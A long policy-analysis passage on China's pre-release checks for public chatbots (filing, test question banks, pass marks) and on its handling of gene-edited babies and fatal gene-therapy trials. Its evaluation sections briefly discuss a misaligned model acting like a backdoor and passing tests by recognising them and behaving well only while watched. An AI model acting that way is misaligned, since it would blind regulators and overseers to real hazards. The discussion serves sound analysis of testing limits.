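A decision to slow a programme the state wants is better evidence, provided we consider its timing. Beijing suspended approvals for new nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it always puts ambition ahead of safety. But the suspension alone doesn't show whether the state is cautious in general or only when circumstances allow, because a country with other sources of electricity and no rival to beat can wait without losing much. A pause that Beijing chose while it was behind a rival and badly needed the technology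 would better distinguish the two.

The boldest claim in the careless-state view is about disclosure, and a handful of promptly reported accidents would weaken that view. Concealed accidents would weaken the cautious-state view less, because a government can hide an accident from its public and from foreigners and still repair the cause, as military programmes in many countries have done. For an AGI programme, the secrecy that matters most is between the laboratory and the leaders who could order it to stop, and outsiders are least able to observe that kind.

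## Generative AI: what the state checks before a model reaches the public

China's checks on chatbots grew out of regulations that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users of shopping and video apps see next. According to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the CAC was responding to public anger at online shops that charged some customers more than others and at platforms that exploited delivery workers. It set up a national algorithm registry and required companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launch. The regulator might therefore learn about a product after the public did. In January 2023 the CAC extended the filing requirement to deepfakes.

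By then ChatGPT was six weeks old. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, which Huang, Toner and colleagues translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The draft moved the check to before the launch, since a provider would have to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering generative AI to the public. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. It kept the early check but weakened much of the rest, as the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) makes clear:

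| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt until the developer offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | For every public service | For services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
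| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Developers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Developers must correct the model, with no deadline |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Up to termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service, with no fine |

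Some of these concessions reveal little about Beijing's appetite for risk. No developer could have obeyed the rule on true and accurate output, and the largest fine, about $14,000, was trivial for Baidu. The research exemption is better evidence, because the CAC could have kept some authority over laboratories and chose to give it up. However, the draft's Chinese wording is loose, and a lenient official might have read it as covering only research that led to a public service. The political rules barely changed. Both versions require "core socialist values" and ban content that promotes subversion or separatism.

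The pressure for these changes came from a weak economy, the shock of ChatGPT and lobbying by companies. The Carnegie Endowment names Baidu, which had opened its ERNIE Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, as one of the main companies that lobbied for softer rules. Washington had also restricted exports of advanced chips the previous October, and nobody yet knew that the effect would be modest. The rule on training data was a particular worry because early Chinese models built on open ones such as Meta's Llama, which had learned from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that carry material censored in China. A strict rule would have set developers back by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

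Part of the data rule later reappeared in a technical standard. A committee linked to the CAC issued detailed requirements in February 2024, and these became a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Under the standard, a developer may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. The standard is formally a recommended one, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

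### Where the rules stop

The Interim Measures cover the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other professional bodies that develop and use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".

This exemption has no limit on computing power or on what a model can do. Under these rules, a laboratory can let the most capable model in the country run its experiments without telling the CAC. It can also sell access to the model abroad. The rules would also not cover a ministry that used a model only internally, because it would not be offering a public service.

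Among public services, the assessment and filing duties apply to those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The only official guidance on this phrase is a 2018 regulation that lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and anything else through which people can express opinions. *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that the phrase could cover almost all internet services. It is less clear whether the duties apply to products sold only to businesses, or to developers who publish open weights without running a service.

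So the duty to file depends on whether the public can use the model. A developer must complete the whole procedure for a simple companion chatbot that is open to the public, but not for an internal system that does much of a laboratory's research.

### How a developer files

A company that has trained a chatbot and wants to put it in China's app stores begins with the old algorithm registry. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the company first submits its own details and shows who is responsible for algorithm security. Once an official has approved these, it describes the algorithm and the product, and attaches a risk assessment and a summary for the public. The CAC is supposed to finish within thirty working days, but the firm had seen the process take more than two months because officials sent documents back for revision.

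A recommendation engine would need only the first filing, but for a public chatbot the authorities also ask for a second, much harder one that the published rules hardly describe. The best account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a post in the ChinaTalk newsletter by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The start-up has to submit a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

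The national standard now gives minimum sizes and pass marks for the self-assessment:

| What the developer tests | Smallest question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions covering 17 of the risks | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
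| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and gender | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Whether the training data is clean | None | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean in the human check and 98% in the software check |

The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions China. Such a chatbot would never say anything forbidden, but it would be useless, so the developer has to show that its chatbot will discuss the country's political system without breaking the rules. The start-up also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it must update every week. It must update the question banks every month.

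Regulators may ask for far more than these minimums. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the questions it would refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures predate the national standard and may describe what regulators demanded of large companies.

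The start-up then creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can try the model before its release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC pays outside agencies to run these tests. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, which can take several rounds. The file also goes to the central CAC. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how much the provinces decide. Some said the provinces run their own tests, while others said they only forward the documents. Practice may differ between provinces.

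Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. The start-up has to display the model's name and filing number in its app, and should assess the model again after any important update. Bit Wise found that officials stay in touch with companies after launch, much as they do with other online platforms.

### Registration and the licence question

A second company that builds a homework helper on the start-up's chatbot needs only to register with the local office, because it calls a model that the CAC has already accepted. The CAC publishes separate counts for filings and registrations.

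Observers have disagreed about whether filing is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the process more like licensing. Bit Wise examined the question, and its interviews support Sheehan. Officials test a public chatbot before release and can keep it offline until they are satisfied with it. App stores also check for an algorithm filing and can refuse a product that lacks one. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the system "a de-facto licensing regime".

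Filing works as a licence for a new model that the public will use. It is an unusual licence because the rules never call it a permit and, as one lawyer told Bit Wise, a company can't really fail, only be told to try again. Zhang's description fits registration better, and registered applications now make up more than 40% of all entries on the CAC's lists.

### How many services get through

The CAC cleared its first chatbots, ERNIE Bot and ten other models, in August 2023. The lists have grown quickly since then:

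| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 11 | No count published |
| August 2024 | 190 | No count published |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figure for August 2024 is Bit Wise's. Those for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. The latest are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October alone the CAC accepted 133 services, or about two a day. Registrations have grown faster still. There were 481 at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*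 (2026), and almost twice as many eight months later.

These totals show that filing no longer holds back the industry as a whole, if it ever did. We can't tell from them how strict the reviewers are, because the CAC doesn't publish rejections or say how often it sends models back. By one outside estimate from May 2024, China had 305 models, of which only about 45% had filed successfully. But research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

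The procedure has probably delayed some products. Baidu announced ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until the end of August, though the final rules were not yet in force for most of that time. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024 but gained Chinese approval only in July 2026, as Tate reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026). Apple was also reportedly arranging to work with Baidu and Alibaba, so safety checks may explain only part of the delay.

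By 2024 the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models, and in August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

Regulators also act after release. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that regulators removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, although some officials feared that too much regulation would leave China in the second tier. In 2026 regulators began a campaign against misuse of AI applications. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists. "Dealt with"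 could mean anything from a warning to removal, but many products evidently reach the public without passing the checks, or break the rules afterwards.

### What the 31 risks cover

The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under violations of socialist core values, nine under discrimination, five under commercial violations, seven under violations of other people's rights, and two apply only to sensitive services such as medicine and finance. Sorted by the kind of harm, they look like this:

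| Kind of harm | Number | What the standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Political content, or content that officials can easily treat as political | 7 | Subversion of the state; harm to national security or the national image; separatism and social instability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
| Ordinary harms | 24 | Violence and pornography; nine kinds of discrimination; five commercial wrongs, such as leaking trade secrets; seven personal wrongs, such as defamation and breach of privacy; inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services |
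| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | None |

The boundary between the top two rows is debatable. Every government worries about incitement to terrorism, and only the first three entries are plainly about protecting the Party and the state. But even if all seven count as political, most of the harms on the list are ones a European or American regulator would recognise.

The empty row, on dangerous capabilities, matters more for AGI. These are things a model can do that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving its supervisors. A good tester would probably include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to another person's health, but the standard doesn't require one. It also doesn't require any test of the full extent of what a model can do.

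One requirement outside the list comes closer, because it makes developers regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs, and repair any they find. A misaligned model that behaved well until an opportunity to misbehave arose would have something similar to a backdoor. But an assessor only has to confirm that the developer has a method for finding backdoors and has kept records of using it. There is no pass mark, and nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor that a model developed on its own.

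### What a 1,000-question test can miss

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 prompts, at random, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the failure about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If the software check uses another 1,000 questions, the two checks together will still miss it about 82% of the time. A developer would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day.

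Even if the failure did appear, the model would pass, because one bad answer in 1,000 gives a score of 99.9% and the pass mark is 90%. The test measures how often a chatbot misbehaves. That is the wrong design for a failure that must never happen, though it makes sense for rude or biased answers, because each does limited harm and the developer can correct the model later.

The pass mark also combines all 31 risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on one risk, the minimum for political content and discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, so a model that failed every one would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. The CAC would never accept such failures on the subject of Xi Jinping, and its own testers would notice them, but the pass mark might be the only check on a hazard that nobody at the CAC was looking for.

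The calculation assumes that the model fails as often in the test as it does with ordinary users. Testers write questions to provoke bad answers, so they may find a rare failure sooner than the calculation suggests. But a misaligned model that recognised the test could behave well throughout, and then no number of questions would reveal the problem.

### Caution or censorship

Much of this checking appears to be censorship. The duty to file depends on influence over public opinion, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the regulators' main concern. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report that officials were testing the models of ByteDance, Alibaba and others to ensure they "embody core socialist values". The results are visible in the products. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders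 put the same politically sensitive questions to three Chinese chatbots and found that all of them kept strictly to official positions, sometimes reciting government language word for word.

On the other reading, the state is cautious and checks a powerful new technology before people use it. The strongest evidence is that Beijing was willing to hinder Chinese companies even while it was desperate to catch up with America. They had to wait for approval, and when the start-up Zhipu filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules. Censorship alone also doesn't explain why developers have to test for age discrimination or leaked trade secrets.

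The censorship reading explains the design better. A government worried mainly about what AI can do would check the most capable models first, whether or not the public could use them, but this one checks whatever the public can talk to. The Asia Society paper makes a similar point about enforcement, noting that chatbots must pass an official review of their political content, while the rules largely leave companies to audit themselves for discrimination. Still, the checks burden industry, which shows that Beijing will hold back a product it wants when it takes a danger seriously, and so far it has taken political danger most seriously.

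Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that the same machinery could test for other hazards. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system built for social control could become a powerful tool for governing the risks of frontier AI. The CAC already has early access to models, the power to delay them, and companies used to obeying it. It has also begun to look beyond speech. In December 2025, Beijing proposed rules for companion chatbots, partly to prevent users from becoming dependent on them and to make companies intervene when someone shows signs of self-harm. The rules took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's latest notice includes one such service among the new filings.

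Adding a hazard to the list would be fairly easy. The CAC could add biological weapons to the standard as a 32nd risk, set a pass mark of 100% and hire people who know what to ask. Checking a model before its developers start using it would be harder, because the Interim Measures don't apply at that stage. Beijing would need a new rule, perhaps in the general AI law that it has yet to pass. It would also have to take back the authority over research that it gave up in 2023, when China was behind and its companies complained, as they would if it fell behind again.

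### How American practice differs

American law puts more weight on catastrophic risks than Chinese law does, and gives officials less power over ordinary releases. California requires large developers to plan for an AI system escaping human control or causing many deaths, but it doesn't make a company wait for an official to test its chatbot and approve the answers. China's rules focus more on controlling information and protecting data, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times.

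US actions in June 2026 complicated this contrast. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

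Which government is stricter therefore depends on the kind of model. Beijing is much stricter about everyday chatbots and has reviewed well over a thousand of them. For the most capable models, the only known interventions are by the US government. No published case shows the CAC holding back a model because of its capabilities, but the CAC does not disclose rejections, so one could have happened without outsiders knowing.

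The Chinese system is also more predictable than the American one. A Chinese developer can look up how many questions to prepare and what score to reach, though officials may then ask for more. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

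## Gene-edited babies: whether the state prevents harm or punishes it afterwards

China's internet regulator tests chatbots before the public can use them, but no government body examined the work of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, before he used gene-edited embryos to start two pregnancies. After the first births became public in November 2018, the state investigated him, imprisoned him and rewrote its laws. Two children nevertheless died in Chinese gene-editing trials in 2025, and the public learned of their deaths only after American journalists investigated.

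### The experiment and the rules against it

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and edited the embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. They targeted CCR5, a gene that allows HIV to infect cells (Liu, 2020, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). Children without a working copy might resist the virus.

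This was germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any children can pass the change on to their own descendants. They could also pass on mutations caused by a cut in the wrong place. The embryos were healthy and there were other ways to stop parents from passing on HIV, so the children ran these risks for very little benefit.

Chinese rules already forbade the experiment. The science and health ministries' 2003 ethics guidelines allowed researchers to edit human embryos but not to implant them or grow them for more than 14 days, according to the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies*. The technical standards for fertility clinics also prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. But the guidelines carried no penalties, clinics that broke the fertility rules risked a fine of at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and criminal law contained no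 offence of making gene-edited babies.

The main safeguard was an ethics committee at the researcher's own institution. According to China Daily, the court that later convicted He Jiankui found that he had forged the ethical review documents. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu wrote in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that he also paid each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) to keep the trial confidential. The state had decided by 2003 that this experiment was unacceptable, but for the next fifteen years it relied largely on researchers' own institutions to prevent it.

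### How much the state knew

Science (2019) reported that Ryan Ferrell, a publicist whom He Jiankui had hired, counted five dozen outsiders who knew or suspected that the experiment was happening. They included leading Chinese and American scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate. Because so many people knew or suspected, the authorities could probably have found out if they had been looking.

Some documents suggest that state bodies funded the experiment. Quartz's *China might have funded the Crispr baby experiment it distanced itself from* describes material that the medical news site STAT obtained, including the research team's slides and patient consent forms. These documents and the trial's registry entry named the national science ministry, a Shenzhen science commission and He Jiankui's public university as funders. Guangdong Province's investigators had concluded that he raised the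 money himself, a contradiction that Williams notes in *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded*. He Jiankui gave a third account, saying the money came partly from his own pocket and partly from a start-up fund the university gave him when it hired him.

Two scholars quoted by BioEdge disagreed about whether the government had backed He Jiankui's work. Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist in New Zealand, thought the government had encouraged it in the hope of a Nobel Prize and then wanted a scapegoat. Mu-ming Poo, who directed a state neuroscience institute in Shanghai, said he would be very surprised if any agency had knowingly funded it, and thought He might have diverted other government grants.

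Poo's explanation seems more likely. A man who forged an ethics approval could also have exaggerated his official backing to reassure patients, and none of the documents shows that an official knew about the plan to implant embryos. But the provincial investigators had an obvious reason to clear the government, so their finding doesn't settle the matter. If public money did pay for the births, the most likely failure was that nobody checked how a grant-holder spent it.

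### From praise to prison

He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he tried to publish it. The journal *Nature* requires researchers to register a clinical trial before they submit a paper about it, so on 8 November 2018 he posted a belated entry in China's public registry. MIT Technology Review found the entry and broke the story on 25 November. He announced the birth of twin girls the next day.

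In some of the first Chinese coverage, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the births a historic breakthrough. It deleted the article within a day. Drexel and Kelley treat such early praise as a sign that Beijing objected mainly to the outcry. A web article deleted so quickly is poor evidence of what the leadership thought. But its editors either didn't know that the rules forbade the experiment or didn't think it mattered, so the ban can't have had much authority.

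Within days, officials ordered an investigation and said the experiment had "blatantly violated" Chinese laws and regulations. Cheng (2019) described foreign criticism as swift and nearly universal, but pressure also came from inside China. Within a day, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement of condemnation (Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023).

The same article describes two earlier controversies that explain the scientists' anger. In 2003 the Shanghai researcher Hui Zhen Sheng created human-rabbit embryos with official approval, but the authorities banned such work as soon as foreigners objected. Britain later allowed it, and China lost its lead. In 2015 Junjiu Huang edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, and some advisers wanted the government to denounce this work too. Bioethicists persuaded the ministries that he had broken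 no rule, and the government backed him. Beijing can therefore resist foreign outrage when a scientist has followed the rules, but He Jiankui had broken them and disgraced colleagues who were trying to shed China's reputation as the "Wild East" of biology.

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), which also revealed that a third gene-edited child had been born. One colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of eighteen months. The health authorities banned all three for life from work in assisted reproduction, and the science ministry barred them from public research funding.

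Illegal medical practice is the crime of treating patients without a medical licence, and nobody on the team had one. Lei and Qiu called it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to that offence. Everything else the court criticised, including the unproven technique and the breach of research ethics, violated regulations but no criminal law. Lei and Qiu praised the court for trying to fill this gap. Other Chinese scholars called the conviction a legal stretch because there was too little medical evidence of serious harm at sentencing. They also worried that prosecutors could use the same charge against researchers who had followed the guidelines.

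The court did not publish its reasoning, so the public could not judge it, and people in China learned of the sentence from Xinhua's report. Scientists could see from the punishment that the state would find some way to imprison someone who caused a similar scandal, but they learned much less about where the legal limit lay.

### What the new laws changed

Within a year of the verdict, China's legislature had passed three laws that dealt with the gap:

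| Law | In force | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 | January 2021 | A duty in national law to follow regulations and ethics in research on human genes and embryos | No penalty of its own |
| Criminal Law, new offence of implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos | March 2021 | Up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven years in especially serious ones | Treatment of living patients |
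| Biosecurity Law | April 2021 | Ethical review, a suitable hospital and qualified staff for clinical research on new biomedical techniques | How the state would supervise each study |

The new offence matters most for germline editing because it applies to the implantation itself, so prosecutors no longer have to wait for harm to appear. Under the old law, a licensed doctor who did what He Jiankui did might have escaped conviction. Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno point out in The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* that a malpractice conviction requires proof of death or grave harm, which might not appear in an edited child for many years.

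The laws did less to improve the quality of local review. Zhu and Moreno warned in 2022 that many ethics committees were "mere formalities" and that few Chinese universities taught bioethics. A group of Chinese scholars from 16 institutions answered a 32-page draft on genetic research with 40 pages of suggested changes, and the government accepted some of them. They also asked it to extend ethical oversight to industry and other privately funded research, but it left this proposal out of the review measures it issued in February 2023. Both trials in which children died in 2025 depended on private money.

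### How other countries restrict germline editing

In 2018 China was among the countries with weaker rules. Liu cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned germline editing by legislation. China, India, Ireland and Japan had only guidelines, nine countries were ambiguous, and the survey classed the United States as restrictive. China's 2021 provision moved it into the larger group, though its maximum sentence is lower than those Liu gives for Britain and France:

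| Country | Main restriction on implanting edited embryos | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| China in 2018 | Ministry guidelines and standards | No specific offence |
| China since 2021 | Criminal law | 7 years |
| Britain | Legislation | 10 years |
| France | Legislation | 20 years |
| United States | Regulators do not consider proposals for trials | No specific offence |

The American entry shows why a criminal ban is an imperfect measure of caution. An American scientist would need federal permission for such a trial, and since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget law to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application. He Jiankui could not have run his trial lawfully in the United States either, although a forged document might have deceived an American clinic too.

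China's ban was therefore ordinary, and its weakness before 2018 was only somewhat unusual. Nobody in any country is known to have implanted edited embryos since then, so the lack of a second Chinese case is weak evidence that the new law works. The state also gives up almost nothing by enforcing the law, because gene-edited babies offer no large industry or military advantage, and most of the world's scientists would refuse to honour the person who made them.

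### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon began promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which he had no expertise. His lifetime ban covered assisted reproduction, and it was unclear which agency should supervise a plan to treat children who were already ill. Joy Zhang and colleagues report that he advertised to patients on social media while officials said nothing in public.

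Chinese academics tried to hold open discussions with He Jiankui, but their institutions refused because they feared the censors. In February 2023 an international group that included the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei held one online, with about 110 participants. He spent less than two minutes on the Duchenne project and would not answer questions he had not prepared for. Mainstream Chinese media then challenged him for the first time, and within 36 hours he stopped marketing to patients.

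After *Nature* called the meeting a publicity stunt, the authorities acted against He Jiankui's critics. They put Lei under heavy pressure, and Chinese participants had to remove mentions of the event from their social media accounts. In March, Lei and others still helped produce a public statement condemning the Duchenne project and protesting against the secrecy of the 2019 trial. A few months later, He Jiankui proposed research on editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, beginning with mice, and said he would not implant any human embryo.

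This episode supports the argument about suppressed memory better than the prison sentence does. Outside experts were doing the state's supervisory work, and officials treated their criticism as a threat to stability.

### A death in an approved trial

Most gene-editing medicine, unlike germline editing, changes only some of a living patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. A mistake may therefore kill the patient but cannot spread to later generations. The patient, or a parent, can also weigh the risk against an existing disease. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a custom-made treatment of this kind to KJ Muldoon, an infant with a life-threatening metabolic disorder, and saved him.

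A month later a Shanghai hospital tried something similar on a six-year-old girl, whom the press calls Mei. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that delays development. The science writer Jane Qiu (2026) reported in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that Mei's case was mild and that she was improving with therapy. Her parents approached Qiu Zilong, a prominent neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who designed a base editor for her, a tool that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. According to Palmgren (2026), in *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*, the editor was too large for one virus, so the team split it between two, which both had to reach the same brain cell for it to work. The team injected trillions of the viruses into her spinal fluid.

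China's national drug regulator never had to approve this. A company that wants to license a drug needs the regulator's permission for its trials, but doctors at major hospitals may test some new therapies once their own hospital agrees. These studies are known as investigator-initiated trials. Other countries have versions of them, though doctors in Philadelphia did need the FDA's permission to treat KJ. The Shanghai city government later investigated, and China Central Television (2026) published its findings in full. Together with press reports, they give this sequence:

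| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approves the trial without the extra safety data it had asked for |
| February 2025 | A safety study in monkeys ends, but Qiu Zilong's team does not promptly send the results to the doctor in charge of the trial |
| 20 February 2025 | The family signs a consent form that mentions serious complications but does not highlight the risk of death |
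| 24 March 2025 | Doctors inject the treatment |
| 31 March 2025 | Mei dies |
| 2 April 2025 | The ethics committee blames a complication of the therapy and calls for an end to the study |
| September 2025 | A district health authority fines the hospital about 24,000 yuan |
| 18 February 2026 | *Nature* publishes the team's animal research, with no mention of Mei |
| 23 July 2026 | *Science* and Retraction Watch reveal her death |
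| 13 November 2026 | Shanghai announces its findings and punishments |

The missing warnings concerned serious harm. All four monkeys in the safety study had moderate to severe liver damage, and one given a high dose also had kidney damage. Yet Qiu Zilong had assured the parents that there would be "no safety catastrophes", McCarthy reports in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*. Steven Gray, an American specialist who designs viruses for gene therapy, told Borrell that the treatment should never have gone to trial (*A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, 2026).

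Payments from the parents made the judgement harder to trust. The city found that they had funded the research with donations of 5.3 million yuan, mostly to the companies that made the viruses and ran the animal tests. They also gave four researchers cash and presents worth about 1.06 million yuan. One of the four, who worked at the hospital and was first author of the *Nature* paper, took 900,000 yuan in cash.

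In *The M Case*, the bioethicist Renzong Qiu (2026) called Qiu Zilong "a second He Jiankui", a rogue without integrity. The comparison describes Qiu Zilong himself better than the oversight system he worked under. He Jiankui had to forge his approval, while Qiu Zilong obtained a real one from a committee that knew the safety file was incomplete. Joy Zhang told McCarthy that the new case was much more worrying because it involved established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities. She is right as far as prevention is concerned, since better policing of eccentric outsiders would not have saved Mei.

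### What changed when the public found out

For almost sixteen months, the death had hardly any consequences. The district authority fined the hospital for poor oversight and failing to register the study as commercially sponsored. The hospital gave the doctor in charge verbal counselling. Yang (2026), in *Chinese scientist faces probe after girl dies ‘after experimental gene therapy’*, puts the fine at about $3,500 and notes that Qiu Zilong faced no public sanction at the time. When the parents discovered the *Nature* paper and demanded its retraction, the university refused.

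The university opened an investigation within days of the exposure. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that *Nature* had added a warning to the paper and that the journal's editors had never heard of a human trial. The Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) published a long article on the case within a week, so the censors did not shut down the subject. The city's report, produced in less than four months, found no fabricated data but detailed the failures of the scientists, the hospital and the ethics committee.

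Qiu Zilong and the hospital researcher who took the cash lost their jobs and are barred from government science projects for five years. The doctor in charge lost his post as head of the hospital's research department, and the head of the ethics office also lost their post. The committee's chairman, a former vice-president of the hospital, received a serious warning from the Party. The city announced no criminal charges.

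The two responses to Mei's death are the clearest evidence in any of these cases that publicity affects punishment, because the medical facts were the same before and after July 2026. Part of the difference may be that senior officials did not know about the death at first. A district office imposed the fine, and nobody has shown that the city's leaders or the central government had heard about Mei before the journalists did. That would hardly excuse the system, since it would mean that officials at the lowest level did not pass on news of a child's death in a world-first experiment.

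The punishments also don't match the harm done. He Jiankui went to prison although no one had shown that the edited children were ill, while the Shanghai scientists whose trial killed a child were dismissed from their jobs. The law partly explains this. The offence created in 2021 covers only embryos, and the hospital's approval protected the Shanghai team from the charge of unlicensed medical practice. Foreign outrage was also far greater over He's experiment in 2018.

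### The HuidaGene death

A second child died in August 2025, in a trial of HG302, a Duchenne treatment from the Shanghai company HuidaGene Therapeutics. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reported that he was the fourth and last patient in the trial, which enrolled only boys aged four to eight. He suffered acute respiratory failure during a severe immune reaction to a high dose of the viruses that carried the gene editor.

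The danger was well known. According to National Business Daily (2026), the company's chief executive told a conference in May 2025 that the first boy, on a low dose, had produced only traces of the protein he needed, so the company would raise the dose to about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight. He later acknowledged that such doses could have serious side effects. He left the company after failing to persuade it to publish a full account of the death.

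HuidaGene announced the death on 5 August 2026, after STAT had investigated it for months. The company said that it had reported the case to the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies on time and sent its analysis to a journal in January. The findings appeared in *Cell* in October. HuidaGene did better than Qiu Zilong's team, which published a paper without mentioning what had happened. Similar doses have also killed children in trials outside China. But other doctors preparing to give high doses waited about a year for a warning, although the company could have issued a short one much sooner.

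A third death, in a trial of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics, came to light that summer. *Three deaths in China shake trust in the country's speedy clinical trial* (Cross, 2026) describes all three groups as competing to be the first to succeed with a new kind of treatment. Three deaths don't establish a death rate, and more than 30,000 people have joined investigator-initiated trials of cell and gene therapies in China since 2015. But nobody can calculate the true rate if hospitals don't disclose deaths, which several researchers told Jane Qiu is common.

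### What Order No. 818 tightens and loosens

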